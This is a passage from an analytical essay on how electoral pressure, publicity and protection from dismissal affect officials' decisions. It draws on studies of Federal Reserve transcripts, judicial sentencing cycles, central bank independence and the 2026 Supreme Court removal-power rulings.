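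A mayor who is well behind has the opposite problem from the one who plays safe. Voters plan to dismiss her, so they look only for a success. They are more likely to find one after a popular decision, so she may pander to get their attention. Attention that voters choose in this way therefore never produces the fake leadership described earlier.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provided an unusual test of how publicity affects debate. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended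 the policy to new ones. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity could turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, who first studied the change, found in 2008 that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) looked for good effects as well as bad ones. It compared what the 19 members serving at the time of the discovery had said in the four years before it with what they said in the four years after.

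Each meeting had two main discussions. Members prepared for weeks for the first, on the state of the economy. In the second, on interest rates, Greenspan spoke first and the others responded. Hansen and colleagues counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a statistical model that sorts words that often occur together into 40 topics, such as inflation or trade, and estimates how much of each speech belongs to each topic. To measure conformity, they took 1,205 statements of policy preference that Meade had classified by hand as agreeing or disagreeing with Greenspan. They identified the topics associated with disagreement and used them to estimate how likely each member was to agree with him at each meeting.

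After 1993 the Federal Reserve's interest-rate discussion became more like a series of speeches. Members spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Some of this may have had other causes, because the economy changed over those years and the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections.

Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with each other. Since career concerns are usually strongest among newcomers, publicity should affect them most. The table shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system, as a percentage of the average before publicity:

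| Discussion | Measure | Extra change among newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Numbers used | +48% |
| Economy | Share of speech about data | +24% |
| Interest rates | Numbers used | +78% |
| Interest rates | Statements made | −34% |
| Interest rates | Questions asked | −52% |
| Interest rates | Estimated probability of not dissenting | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more thoroughly, which is the discipline effect. They also raised a wider range of topics than before when discussing the economy. But once Greenspan had stated his position on interest rates, they joined in less, kept to fewer topics and were less inclined to disagree, which is the conformity effect.

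The evidence for each effect has a weakness. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade's original classifications instead of their own estimates, the newcomers' extra conformity was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. They also repeated the analysis with a pretend change in October 1990 and found almost nothing significant. But newcomers' extra use of numbers in the economic discussion was about as large after the pretend change as after the real one. They attribute this to noise, which is plausible in a small sample, but the result makes that part of the discipline effect less convincing.

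Members might also have moved their real arguments into private conversations. Greenspan used to visit the other governors in Washington before meetings to explain his views. But the results are stronger among the regional bank presidents, who had fewer chances to talk to him informally.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline was at least as important as conformity. They measured a member's influence by how closely others' later discussion matched the topics that member had raised. After publicity, newcomers' influence within a meeting rose by 2% to 7% relative to veterans', depending on the measure. Their influence on the next meeting also rose, including their influence on Greenspan.

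But a shrewd newcomer might have raised topics Greenspan was likely to discuss next anyway, and the measure would still have counted that as influence. The measure also doesn't show whether the committee set better interest rates.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of a changing economy because the experimenter can vary publicity and hold everything else fixed. An experiment by Fehrler and Hughes, which Hansen and colleagues cite, also found that transparency made committee members conform.

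### What to reveal, when and to whom

The case for revealing results before the principal decides on the reward is stronger than that for revealing deliberations. Where one kind of mistake is far more serious than another, whoever reports the results should also report how serious each mistake was, so that a cautious official who closed a sound bridge doesn't look as bad as a careless one who left a dangerous bridge open.

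Voters shouldn't be the only ones checking officials, because they tend to look hardest at unpopular decisions. An auditor who had to examine popular and unpopular decisions alike would remove the advantage of making popular decisions to avoid scrutiny. This is a further argument for the independent auditors Maskin and Tirole favour.

A town can't hide its decision to close a bridge, but it can wait to publish the advice and discussion behind it until the results are known. The Federal Reserve did roughly this with its five-year delay, yet newcomers still seem to have become more reluctant to disagree, so delay probably reduces conformity without eliminating it. Permanent secrecy might protect candour better, but it would remove the publicity that apparently made newcomers prepare more carefully, and it would make favours to friends harder to detect.

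## Do elected officials act differently from appointed ones?

In American states that elect their supreme court judges, those courts reversed 11% of the death sentences they reviewed, compared with 26% in states that appoint them, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Elected Judges Uphold More Death Sentences, Study Finds*. The two groups of states may also differ in their crimes, laws and juries, so the gap doesn't by itself show that elected judges give in to voters.

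Even within one state, an election affects both who becomes a judge and what the judge must do to stay one. Voters who favour harsh punishment may elect someone who sincerely agrees with them. When that judge passes a long sentence, she isn't pandering, because voters selected her for views she already held. To find out whether the wish for re-election changes a judge's decisions, researchers have to compare how the same judge rules under different electoral incentives.

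The simplest way to separate the effect of elections from a judge's character is to follow her through her term. Her character doesn't change with the election calendar, so if she gives longer sentences as an election approaches, the election is the likely reason. Officials who cannot or don't intend to run again offer another comparison because they are no longer trying to keep their office. Timothy Besley and Anne Case used term limits this way in 1995 and found that state taxes and spending changed when a Democratic governor was barred from running again. Occasionally a state changes its rules for choosing judges while they are in office, so the same people decide similar cases under both systems.

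### Sentences before an election

Pennsylvania's trial judges seem unlikely to pander, because after winning a first election they face voters only once every ten years, in a yes-or-no retention vote with no opponent. In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) examined 22,095 sentences from the 1990s for aggravated assault, rape and robbery. They controlled for the official sentencing guidelines, which reflect the crime and the defendant's record, and in one version of the analysis they also controlled for fixed differences between the 425 judges.

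Judges about to face voters gave sentences roughly three to four months longer than judges at the start of a term. The median sentence was about 12 months. Huber and Gordon estimate that approaching elections added at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison time in the cases they studied.

They had predicted that judges would become harsher regardless of their own leanings or their district's. Voters rarely follow a trial judge's work, so they mostly hear about her when a released prisoner commits another crime, or when the police or a victim's family complain. A Chicago judge lost an election in 1986 after acquitting a man accused of attacking a police officer. Excessive harshness attracts less notice, because nearly every convict says his sentence is too long and wrongful convictions come to light years later. Outcome feedback, as described earlier, is therefore much more likely for lenient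 mistakes than for harsh ones.

Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, used data from the same state's sentencing commission and found that judges with a record of severe sentences became more lenient before elections, while lenient judges became more severe. Both teams find that elections affect sentencing, but they disagree about how strict judges respond. If Cohen and colleagues are right, elections pull judges toward the middle, which is easier to defend than a general rise in severity.

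Washington State, where judges run every four years without party labels, provides stronger evidence that the election itself is responsible. *Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2012) studied 18,447 cases of assault, murder, rape and robbery from 1995 to 2006. Sentences were 6.8 months longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning, a difference of about 10% of the average sentence.

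Only 39 of the 456 judges who filed for re-election had an opponent in the primary, but the threat of one seems to have been enough to make judges sentence more harshly. That threat ended in late July, when the deadline for challengers passed, and sentences from unchallenged judges then dropped sharply. If the judges had been reacting to the campaigns for governor or attorney general, the drop would have come in November.

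Judges in their last term before retirement showed no sentencing cycle, although the same judges had shown one when they were still running for re-election. Sentences for less serious crimes, which newspapers cover less, showed no cycle either. Sentences in neighbouring Oregon, where judges run on a different schedule, did not follow Washington's election calendar. It is hard to think of a cause other than the judges' own elections that would explain all three findings.

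Most of the extra prison time came from sentences above the range in the state's guidelines. Judges went above it in about 6% of these cases, and the chance that they would do so rose by 3 percentage points over the election cycle. When Berdejó and Yuchtman recalculated the results as if no judge could leave the range, the extra prison time nearly vanished. Tighter guidelines might therefore prevent much of the pandering, but they would also stop judges from responding to unusually serious crimes. After a US Supreme Court decision in 2004, Washington judges could exceed the range only if a jury found special circumstances or the defendant admitted them.

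### How widespread are these cycles?

Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, applied the same method to ten states. The table gives their estimates for serious violent crimes, with 95% ranges calculated from their simpler measure of statistical error:

| State | How sitting judges keep their seats | Extra months at the end of the cycle | 95% range |
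|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Retention vote | 15.2 | 5 to 25 |
| North Carolina | Nonpartisan election | 3.0 | 1 to 5 |
| Washington | Nonpartisan election | 4.3 | −7 to 15 |
| Minnesota | Nonpartisan election | 2.6 | −2 to 7 |
| Georgia | Nonpartisan election | 1.0 | −6 to 8 |
| Kentucky | Nonpartisan election | 0.3 | −18 to 19 |
| Alabama | Partisan election | 4.4 | −13 to 22 |
| Tennessee | Partisan election | 3.8 | −11 to 19 |
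| Colorado | Retention vote | −0.5 | −22 to 21 |
| Virginia | Reappointment by the legislature | −7.7 | −22 to 7 |

Dippel and Poyker conclude that cycles are present in Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Washington, and clearly absent in Georgia, Minnesota and Kentucky. (Washington's estimate is statistically significant under their main method of calculating errors, which allows for related errors within the same year or season. Pennsylvania's is significant only under the simpler one, and North Carolina's under both.)

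The states where no cycle was found may still have one. The data from Georgia and Minnesota rule out a cycle as large as Pennsylvania's, but not one the size of Washington's or North Carolina's. Kentucky's data rule out very little. The findings from the best-known states probably don't apply everywhere, but the table can't show that elected judges elsewhere ignore their elections.

Competition may explain some of the variation. Challengers appeared in 38% of North Carolina's judicial races and 32% of Washington's, compared with 13% in Georgia and 10% in Minnesota. One judge told Dippel and Poyker that lawyers in the judge's state frowned on running against an incumbent. But challengers were also common in Kentucky and Tennessee. Dippel and Poyker call their evidence suggestive rather than causal because it covers only ten states.

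*Prosecutor Politics* (2021) finds that prison admissions rise when district attorneys are up for election, especially in contested races. This effect shrank between 1986 and 2006 as the American public became less punitive, so elections may make prosecutors harsher only while voters favour harshness.

### Choosing judges and putting pressure on them

In 17 of Kansas's 31 judicial districts, the governor appoints judges, who later face a retention vote. The other 14 hold competitive elections. In *Turnover and Accountability of Appointed and Elected Judges*, Lim (2008) sorted the judges' sentences into five levels of severity. Elected judges chose the most lenient level 2.8% of the time in conservative districts and 41.3% of the time in liberal ones. Among appointed judges, the politics of the district made almost no difference.

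Competition therefore doesn't always lead to harsher sentences, and Kansas's liberal districts are an exception to Huber and Gordon's account. But competition does make a defendant's sentence depend much more on where the trial takes place.

Lim built a model of the careers of 243 judges to separate the effect of wanting to keep the job from the effect of how judges are chosen. A judge who could earn a good living elsewhere has less to lose from defeat, and voters seldom know enough about her earlier career to base their votes on it. Differences in career history therefore help to show how much judges adjust their sentences to keep their jobs. In the model, giving elected judges life tenure would make the most lenient sentences in liberal districts about half as common. Their sentencing would still be very different from that of appointed judges, because elected judges' own views vary more.

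In *Preferences and Incentives of Appointed and Elected Public Officials* (2013), Lim concludes that appointment brings sentences into line with voters' wishes by selecting judges who share voters' views, whereas election relies mainly on judges' desire to be re-elected. Retention votes in Kansas seem to have put little pressure on appointed judges. None lost one between 1980 and 2006, whereas 15.6% of the elected judges who ran in 2000 were defeated. Berdejó and Yuchtman report that Gordon and Huber, also using Kansas data, found sentencing cycles in districts with partisan elections but none in districts with retention votes.

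### Death sentences and party labels

*Judicial Selection and Death Penalty Decisions* (Canes-Wrone, Clark and Kelly, 2014) revisits the comparison of death sentences using better data, with 12,777 votes cast between 1980 and 2006 by supreme court judges in 26 states. Death sentences go to these courts automatically, so judges can't avoid an unpopular case by refusing to hear it.

Canes-Wrone and colleagues expected nonpartisan elections to threaten judges' independence even more than partisan ones, which the American Bar Association had long regarded as the greatest threat. Many voters will follow a judge's party label if the ballot shows one, but without it, all they know about her may be an advertisement accusing her of being soft on murderers. Judges had reason to fear such advertisements after 1986, when California voters removed Chief Justice Rose Bird and two colleagues over their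 death-penalty votes.

After 1986, judges who served under both partisan and nonpartisan elections became about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold a death sentence once their state removed party labels from the ballot. Because the same judges served under both systems, differences in who became a judge can't explain the change. Before 1986, there was no such difference between the two systems.

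The 35-point figure is probably too high for most real cases. It applies where barely half the public supports the death penalty, but support was at least 60% in every case from a state with partisan elections. The gap narrows as support rises, because judges in partisan systems upheld more sentences where the death penalty was more popular, while judges in nonpartisan systems upheld close to 80% whether support was modest or overwhelming. Only two states in the data, Arkansas and North Carolina, made this change after 1986, so other events in either state could have affected the result.

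The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago instead summarizes the research as showing that state supreme courts respond more to public opinion when judges face competitive partisan elections. The disagreement is partly about what "respond" means. Judges in nonpartisan systems sided with the majority more often, but judges in partisan ones were more sensitive to the size of that majority.

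Appointed judges were just as sensitive to public opinion if they needed politicians to reappoint them. Appointment therefore protects a judge from it only if she doesn't have to please an elected politician later. This doesn't show whether longer or permanent terms lead to better decisions.

Other research finds that judges face unusual pressure in nonpartisan elections, where ballots carry no party labels. Lim, Snyder and Strömberg (2015), in *The Judge, the Politician, and the Press*, found that newspaper coverage lengthened sentences for violent crimes when judges faced nonpartisan elections, but had no significant effect when judges were appointed or faced partisan elections. Ash and MacLeod (2016), in *Electoral Institutions and the Performance of Public Officials*, found that judges facing nonpartisan elections produced less work in election years. When states replaced those elections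 with uncontested ones, the quality of sitting judges' work improved. Approval rewards are supposed to increase effort, but these elections had the opposite effect, perhaps because campaigning takes time.

### Did voters get what they were entitled to?

Voters have a legitimate say in how severely the law punishes robbery. In national surveys between 1972 and 2006, 83% of Americans said their local courts were not harsh enough. A judge who sentences more severely before an election might only be doing belatedly what the public has long wanted.

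But the public wants harsher sentences partly because it knows little about the cases. Huber and Gordon cite an experiment by Julian Roberts and a colleague in which people read about a real sentence. Almost all of those who read a newspaper report wanted a harsher sentence, while far fewer of those who read a detailed account of the court proceedings thought it too lenient. By the earlier test, a judge who gives newspaper readers the sentence they want is often pandering.

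Even if voters are right about punishment, they have no reason to want it to depend on how far into a term the judge is. Berdejó and Yuchtman don't claim to know whether the shorter sentences early in a term or the longer ones at the end are better, but they object to similar defendants receiving different sentences for the same crime.

Death-penalty appeals are a clearer case. Voters can decide, through their legislature, whether the state should execute murderers, but the supreme court has to decide whether a particular trial and sentence were lawful, which doesn't depend on how popular executions are. If removing party labels from ballots changes how judges vote, at least some of their votes did not follow their own reading of the law.

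In a nationally representative survey experiment, Stone and Olson's *Elections Improve Support for State Trial Court Judges in the United States* found that Americans still preferred elected judges to appointed ones. The method of selection didn't affect how legitimate they considered the courts, however. Voters may value having the choice even when using it leads to worse decisions, as some of Woon's laboratory subjects apparently did.

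### Electricity prices and borrowing costs

Elections look better when the issue is the price of electricity. In many states, a public commission sets the price that a local monopoly may charge. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, argue that appointment lets the companies' interests prevail. Voters have only one vote for governor and base it on issues such as taxes or schools, so a governor loses little by appointing commissioners who suit the industry. If commissioners run for office, electricity is the only issue in the race, and the winner is likely to side with consumers.

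Besley and Coate compared 40 states from 1960 to 1997. According to Besley's summary, households in states with elected regulators paid about $60 a year less at 1992 prices, after allowing for costs and other differences. On this account, elected regulators are more responsive to the public than appointed ones, who neglect it.

However, none of the 40 states changed its system during those years, so the comparison can't follow the same state or regulator under both. States with cheap sources of power may also be more willing to elect their regulators. The evidence that electing regulators has an effect weakened when Guerriero (2006), in *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies*, accounted for why states choose one system or the other.

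Low prices can also be a form of pandering. A company can't move a power station once it's built, so a regulator can please voters by holding the price below what would repay the investment. Customers benefit until the company stops building or maintaining its plant. A researcher would have to compare investment and the reliability of supply many years later to know whether informed voters would have chosen the lower price.

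The evidence favours appointing city treasurers rather than electing them. Alexander Whalley's 2013 study of Californian cities found that those with appointed treasurers paid 13% to 23% less to borrow than those with elected ones. Pandering can't easily explain this, because voters don't want their city to pay more interest. A more likely reason is that a council or city manager can check whether an applicant understands the bond market, while most voters can't. Voters give up little by letting someone better informed choose when the work is technical and everyone agrees on the goal.

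### Presidents and the electoral calendar

Presidents have no appointed counterparts to compare them with, so Canes-Wrone and Shotts relied on approval ratings and the timing of elections. In the 235 budget decisions described earlier, presidents and the public agreed 51% of the time, Newswise reports. They agreed more than 90% of the time on health, crime and Social Security (the public pension system), but only 32% of the time on defence and foreign aid.

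A president's popularity affected whether he followed public opinion, but only when an election was near. In that period, as their approval rose, presidents followed opinion more if their approval was below 50% and less if it was above 60%. A general wish to be liked would not produce this pattern.

It is less clear that voters were badly served. People know a good deal about health care and crime from their own lives, and how much to spend on them is partly a matter of preference. A president who agrees with voters on these issues may simply be representing them. The influence of the election calendar is more suspicious, because a policy that suits voters in an election year would usually have suited them two years earlier. Even so, budget proposals can't show whether a president knew better than voters.

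### Mexico's elected judges

The United States elects judges only at the state and local level, but Mexico has begun to elect federal judges. Most Mexican federal judges previously rose through a professional career with competitive examinations. Under a 2024 constitutional reform, voters chose all nine members of the Supreme Court and about half of the other federal judges on 1 June 2025, with turnout of about 13%. The reform scheduled elections for the rest in 2027.

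Ballots carried no party labels, and most voters faced long lists of names they had never heard. Printed guides telling people whom to vote for circulated widely beforehand, and all nine winners of Supreme Court seats were listed in them. Observers from the Organization of American States advised other countries in the region not to copy the system. The American evidence suggests that such voters will rely on whatever campaign information reaches them, which gives its suppliers considerable influence.

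Under the reform, Supreme Court members can't run again, so their votes should mainly reflect who was selected, along with any hopes of a later career. Other federal judges can seek another term after nine years. If they behave like Washington's judges, any effect of re-election on their decisions will be small at first and grow in the early 2030s, so comparing their early rulings with those of career judges will mostly measure the effect of selection.

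## Does protecting decision-makers from dismissal improve their decisions?

The mayor might get a franker report on her bridge if she hired the engineer on a contract she couldn't end. He would lose nothing by telling her it was unsafe, but he would also lose nothing by skipping the inspection. Insulation means rules that make an agent's position depend less on approval. It weakens both the incentive to please and the incentive to work, so its value depends on what the agent does once nobody can easily dismiss him.

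### What each kind of protection removes

| Protection | What the principal can no longer do | What can still sway the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Life tenure, as for US federal judges | Dismiss the agent or refuse to reappoint him | Promotion to a higher court, reputation |
| A long fixed term, such as 14 years for a Federal Reserve governor | Refuse to renew the appointment for many years | A later job, or promotion to chair |
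| Dismissal only for cause, meaning a fault such as neglect of duty | Dismiss the agent over a disagreement | Reappointment, or a search for some fault |
| Academic tenure | Dismiss a professor for unwelcome findings | Grants, publication, pay |
| A protected civil service | Replace the staff when the government changes | Postings, promotion, pay |

A long term delays the reward for winning approval but doesn't remove it. An official who values next year's rewards at 90% of this year's gives a reappointment 13 years away about a quarter of the weight of one due now. That weight rises to its full value by the end of the term, which is why Pennsylvania's judges could still have a sentencing cycle with ten-year terms. A single non-renewable term removes the motive to seek approval for reappointment, but the official still has reason to please his next employer.

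### Which decisions suit independent officials

Maskin and Tirole compared judges and politicians by asking whether officials' aims are more reliable than public opinion. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini instead compare how hard each kind of official works and how able each is likely to be. In their model, the politician wants to be re-elected, while the independent official, whom they call a bureaucrat, wants professional peers and future employers to think well of his ability.

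A simplified version uses Holmström's model of talent, effort and luck. Suppose luck has a standard deviation of 1, and effort a lowers utility by a²/2. The politician gains 1 from winning, which happens if results are at least as good as voters expected. The independent official gains 1 for each point of estimated talent.

| Standard deviation of talent | Politician's effort | Independent official's effort |
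|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

When talent varies widely, it decides most elections, and a little more effort seldom changes who wins. Peers, however, learn a lot about talent from each result, so the independent official has more reason to produce a good one. When most candidates are about equally able, peers learn little and the politician works harder. (The levels depend on how much each official values the prize, so only the direction of change means anything.)

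Alesina and Tabellini conclude that independent officials suit technical tasks that depend more on ability than effort, and tasks for which it is unclear who has the ability. The working-paper version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* adds that politicians do better when the public's wishes may change, or when a good decision involves several policies and compensation for the losers. Politicians do worse when a small, powerful group has a lot at stake.

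For the bridge, this suggests leaving the inspection to a protected engineer and the budget to the mayor. But politicians decide what to delegate, and they may decide on other grounds. Alesina and Tabellini find no general answer on who should redistribute income, since it depends on what instructions an independent official can be given, yet politicians prefer to keep that task either way. They may be more willing to give up a risky task, such as setting interest rates, because someone else can then take the blame.

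### Central banks

Setting interest rates also raises a problem that economists call time inconsistency, in which policymakers are tempted to break a promise that was sensible to make. If workers and firms have agreed on wages in the belief that prices won't rise, a government facing an election can create jobs for a while by letting prices rise unexpectedly. Suppose each percentage point of surprise inflation gives the government a benefit of 4, and inflation of π per cent does harm of π²/2. The government then chooses 4% inflation, where the marginal harm equals the marginal benefit.

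The next time, everyone expects 4% and builds it into wages. The government still chooses 4%, because anything lower would now cause unemployment. It incurs the loss of 8 and gains no jobs. A central banker who values surprise inflation at only 1, because he faces no election, would produce 1% inflation and a loss of 0.5. The problem doesn't depend on voters' ignorance, and even perfectly informed voters would gain from constraining the government. Central banks are therefore an imperfect test of whether insulation prevents pandering, although they are the best-studied case.

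In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988, using other researchers' ratings of how independent each central bank was. Average inflation was about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks were rated most independent, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, whose banks were rated near the bottom. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment, so it seemed to lower inflation without a tradeoff.

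But Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have wanted a strong central bank and also insisted on stable prices under any law. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that opposition to inflation, particularly from the financial sector, explained both central bank independence and low inflation. A comparison of 16 countries can't rule this out.

Following the same country through a reform is more informative, because its attitude to inflation usually changes slowly. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, did this and found that inflation fell most after reforms in countries where rulers faced moderate constraints. Rulers who faced few constraints could ignore the new law, while those who faced many had less bad policy to correct. Countries still choose when to reform, often because they have tired of inflation, so this evidence only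 partly answers Posen's objection.

*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) examines pressure on the Federal Reserve, whose legal protection changed little for most of the period studied, 1933 to 2016. Drechsel searched American presidents' daily schedules from those years and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Richard Nixon accounted for 160 of them and Bill Clinton for 6.

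A president may talk to Federal Reserve officials only to get advice, so a count of conversations doesn't measure pressure. Drechsel therefore relied on an episode in which the president's motive is well documented. In the second half of 1971, Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the next year's election and had 34 conversations with the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, a friend and fellow Republican, who reportedly gave in.

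Drechsel's statistical model tracks conversations, interest rates, prices, output and government finances quarterly. He defines political pressure as a disturbance that increases conversations, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and he assumes that such a disturbance explains most of the jump in conversations in late 1971. He can then use the model to estimate the effects of such disturbances in other years.

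Ten extra conversations in a quarter lower interest rates by about one percentage point and leave prices about 4% higher after several years. Half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, would amount to 17 conversations and raise prices by about 7%. But prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, so most of that inflation had other causes. Drechsel finds little sign that pressure raised output or reduced unemployment, so presidents who pressed for lower interest rates may have raised inflation without getting the boom they wanted.

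The method assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so only the size and persistence of the rise are findings. The estimates are also imprecise. The range with a 68% probability of containing the true effect on prices excludes zero only at some points in the following years, and the range for output includes a sizeable gain. Nixon also cut the dollar's link to gold in August 1971, which could have raised prices by itself. Drechsel checked this by looking for a general inflationary disturbance in 1971, without using the conversations, and found only a short-lived rise in prices. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s gave similar results.

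Drechsel suggests that pressure does more harm when people can see it. He estimates that it raises expected inflation much more than an ordinary interest rate cut does, and that its effect on prices is stronger when he also accounts for newspaper coverage. This fits the wage example, in which a government gains nothing from inflation that everyone expects.

The law protected Burns from dismissal over a policy disagreement, as it protected the governors who served under Clinton. But he could still be swayed by his friendship with Nixon and by his wish to remain chairman, a post that comes up for renewal every four years. Drechsel's results are good evidence that political pressure is harmful, but they also show that legal protection is not enough to stop it.

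### Do protected people stop working?

Central bankers are few and closely watched, so they are a poor guide to how protection affects ordinary workers' effort. *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* (2005), by Andrea Ichino and Regina Riphahn, followed 858 newly hired white-collar workers at a large Italian bank. The bank could dismiss them easily during a short probation period but not afterwards. Their absences rose significantly once probation ended. Some may have been coming to work ill during probation, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

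Academic tenure is supposed to free professors to pursue risky or unpopular ideas. Jonathan Brogaard, Joseph Engelberg and Edward Van Wesep tested part of this claim in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (2018), which covers academics who passed through the top 50 economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. The number of papers these academics published and the share that became highly cited both peaked around tenure and fell for the next ten years. If tenure had encouraged bold work, they should have had more great successes along with more failures.

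However, universities grant tenure after a successful period, and such periods tend to end with or without tenure. Holmström's engineer, who had no tenure, also worked less hard as his reputation became settled. The main argument for protecting professors is that it makes them more willing to publish findings that their colleagues or funders dislike, and citations don't measure that.

The evidence from government reforms is more favourable. Arianna Ornaghi studied American police departments in cities where state law required a merit system, which limits politicians' control over hiring and firing. The requirement depended on a city's population, so she compared cities just above and just below the threshold. Property crime was lower under merit systems in the first ten years. Diana Moreira and Santiago Pérez studied the Pendleton Act of 1883, which introduced examinations for many federal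 jobs. They found that customs offices hired people with better professional backgrounds and kept them longer, but did not collect revenue more cheaply.

Neither reform seems to have caused the idleness one might expect from the Italian bank's experience. But both also changed how people got their jobs, and better recruits may have made up for weaker incentives. A government that copies only the protection from dismissal may therefore not get the same result.

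Few studies measure honesty and effort in the same people. The evidence on judges comes closest. Less electoral pressure went with steadier sentencing in Washington and better work in the states that Ash and MacLeod studied. But judges may be unusual, because their work is public, other judges read it, and many presumably chose the job because they cared about doing it well.

### Whom does an independent official answer to?

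An official protected from dismissal may pursue her own aims, like the judges in Maskin and Tirole's model whose preferences differ from the public's. She may also seek approval from someone else. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, the independent official works hard because his peers are watching, which serves the public only if they reward what the public needs. A central bank economist may be as reluctant to contradict leading economists as a mayor is to contradict voters. People also defer to a chairman who can't dismiss them, as junior members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee did after it agreed to publish its transcripts.

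The US Supreme Court made a related argument on 29 June 2026, when it removed one group of officials' protection from dismissal. The case began in March 2025, when President Donald Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The law allowed him to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He alleged none of these, and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

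In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. The Court reasoned that voters can hold a president responsible for the executive branch only if he can remove the people who exercise its power. It added that freedom from the president often brings only "increased subservience to congressional direction". On that view, protecting officials from dismissal puts them under someone else's control and makes it harder for voters to see whose.

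The argument for allowing dismissal is strongest where an agency makes choices that voters could reasonably want to reverse, such as how strictly to regulate an industry. It is much weaker where the official's job is to report a fact or judge a particular case, because a president who can dismiss a commissioner over policy can also dismiss one for finding that a political ally broke the law.

The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent Congress had relied on when it created other agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. Congress could still require a minimum number of members, or a larger majority, before a commission acts, although either rule might slow or block its decisions. Five months is too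 short to tell whether commissioners have started to decide cases differently.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court voted five to four to uphold Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal. Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, in August 2025 over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. She denies it and says his real aim is to force interest rates down.

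The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the government argued the president alone decides what counts as cause. That would give governors very little protection, because he could search any governor's past for a pretext. The Court disagreed, saying that the misconduct must pass a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious it is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. It also required notice and a chance to reply, which Cook had not received. The lower courts still had to decide whether the allegation against Cook was true and whether it would be sufficient cause.

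The result matches Alesina and Tabellini's advice about technical tasks and time inconsistency, but the Court relied on history, treating the Federal Reserve as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, whose independence the country's founders had accepted. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw a "serious tension" with the Slaughter ruling. An exception based on history doesn't help an agency that does equally technical work but has no eighteenth-century predecessor.

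In October 2026, the president set up a committee to hear the allegations against Fed governor Lisa Cook, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its three members are his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, and Andrea Lucas and Keith Sonderling, whom he also chose for senior posts. Cook refused in November to appear. In a letter quoted in ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), her lawyer called the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision". The administration has scheduled the hearing for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). Cook has kept her seat so far, but other governors have seen that disagreeing with the president may lead to a long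 and unpleasant investigation.

### The dismissal of the chief statistician

The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official US figures on jobs and prices, has much less protection. The post carries a four-year term, but the president can end it early. On 1 August 2025, the bureau reported weak job growth and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the figures rigged, without offering evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the post in 2019, called the dismissal "groundless".

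Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew his name after some Republicans objected. The next nominee, Brett Matsumoto, had worked at the bureau since 2015. He told senators that he didn't believe its data had been fabricated, according to the Miami Herald, and they confirmed him 51 to 47 on 7 August 2026.

Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, found no evidence that anyone manipulated the figures in the year between McEntarfer's dismissal and Matsumoto's confirmation. The bureau kept reporting bad news, including months of job losses. A few hours before Matsumoto was confirmed, it published the largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's dismissal.

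The dismissal may still have done harm if it made people doubt the figures. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that harm using an index that counts newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy. The index averaged 251 in the week before the dismissal and 378 in the week that began with it.

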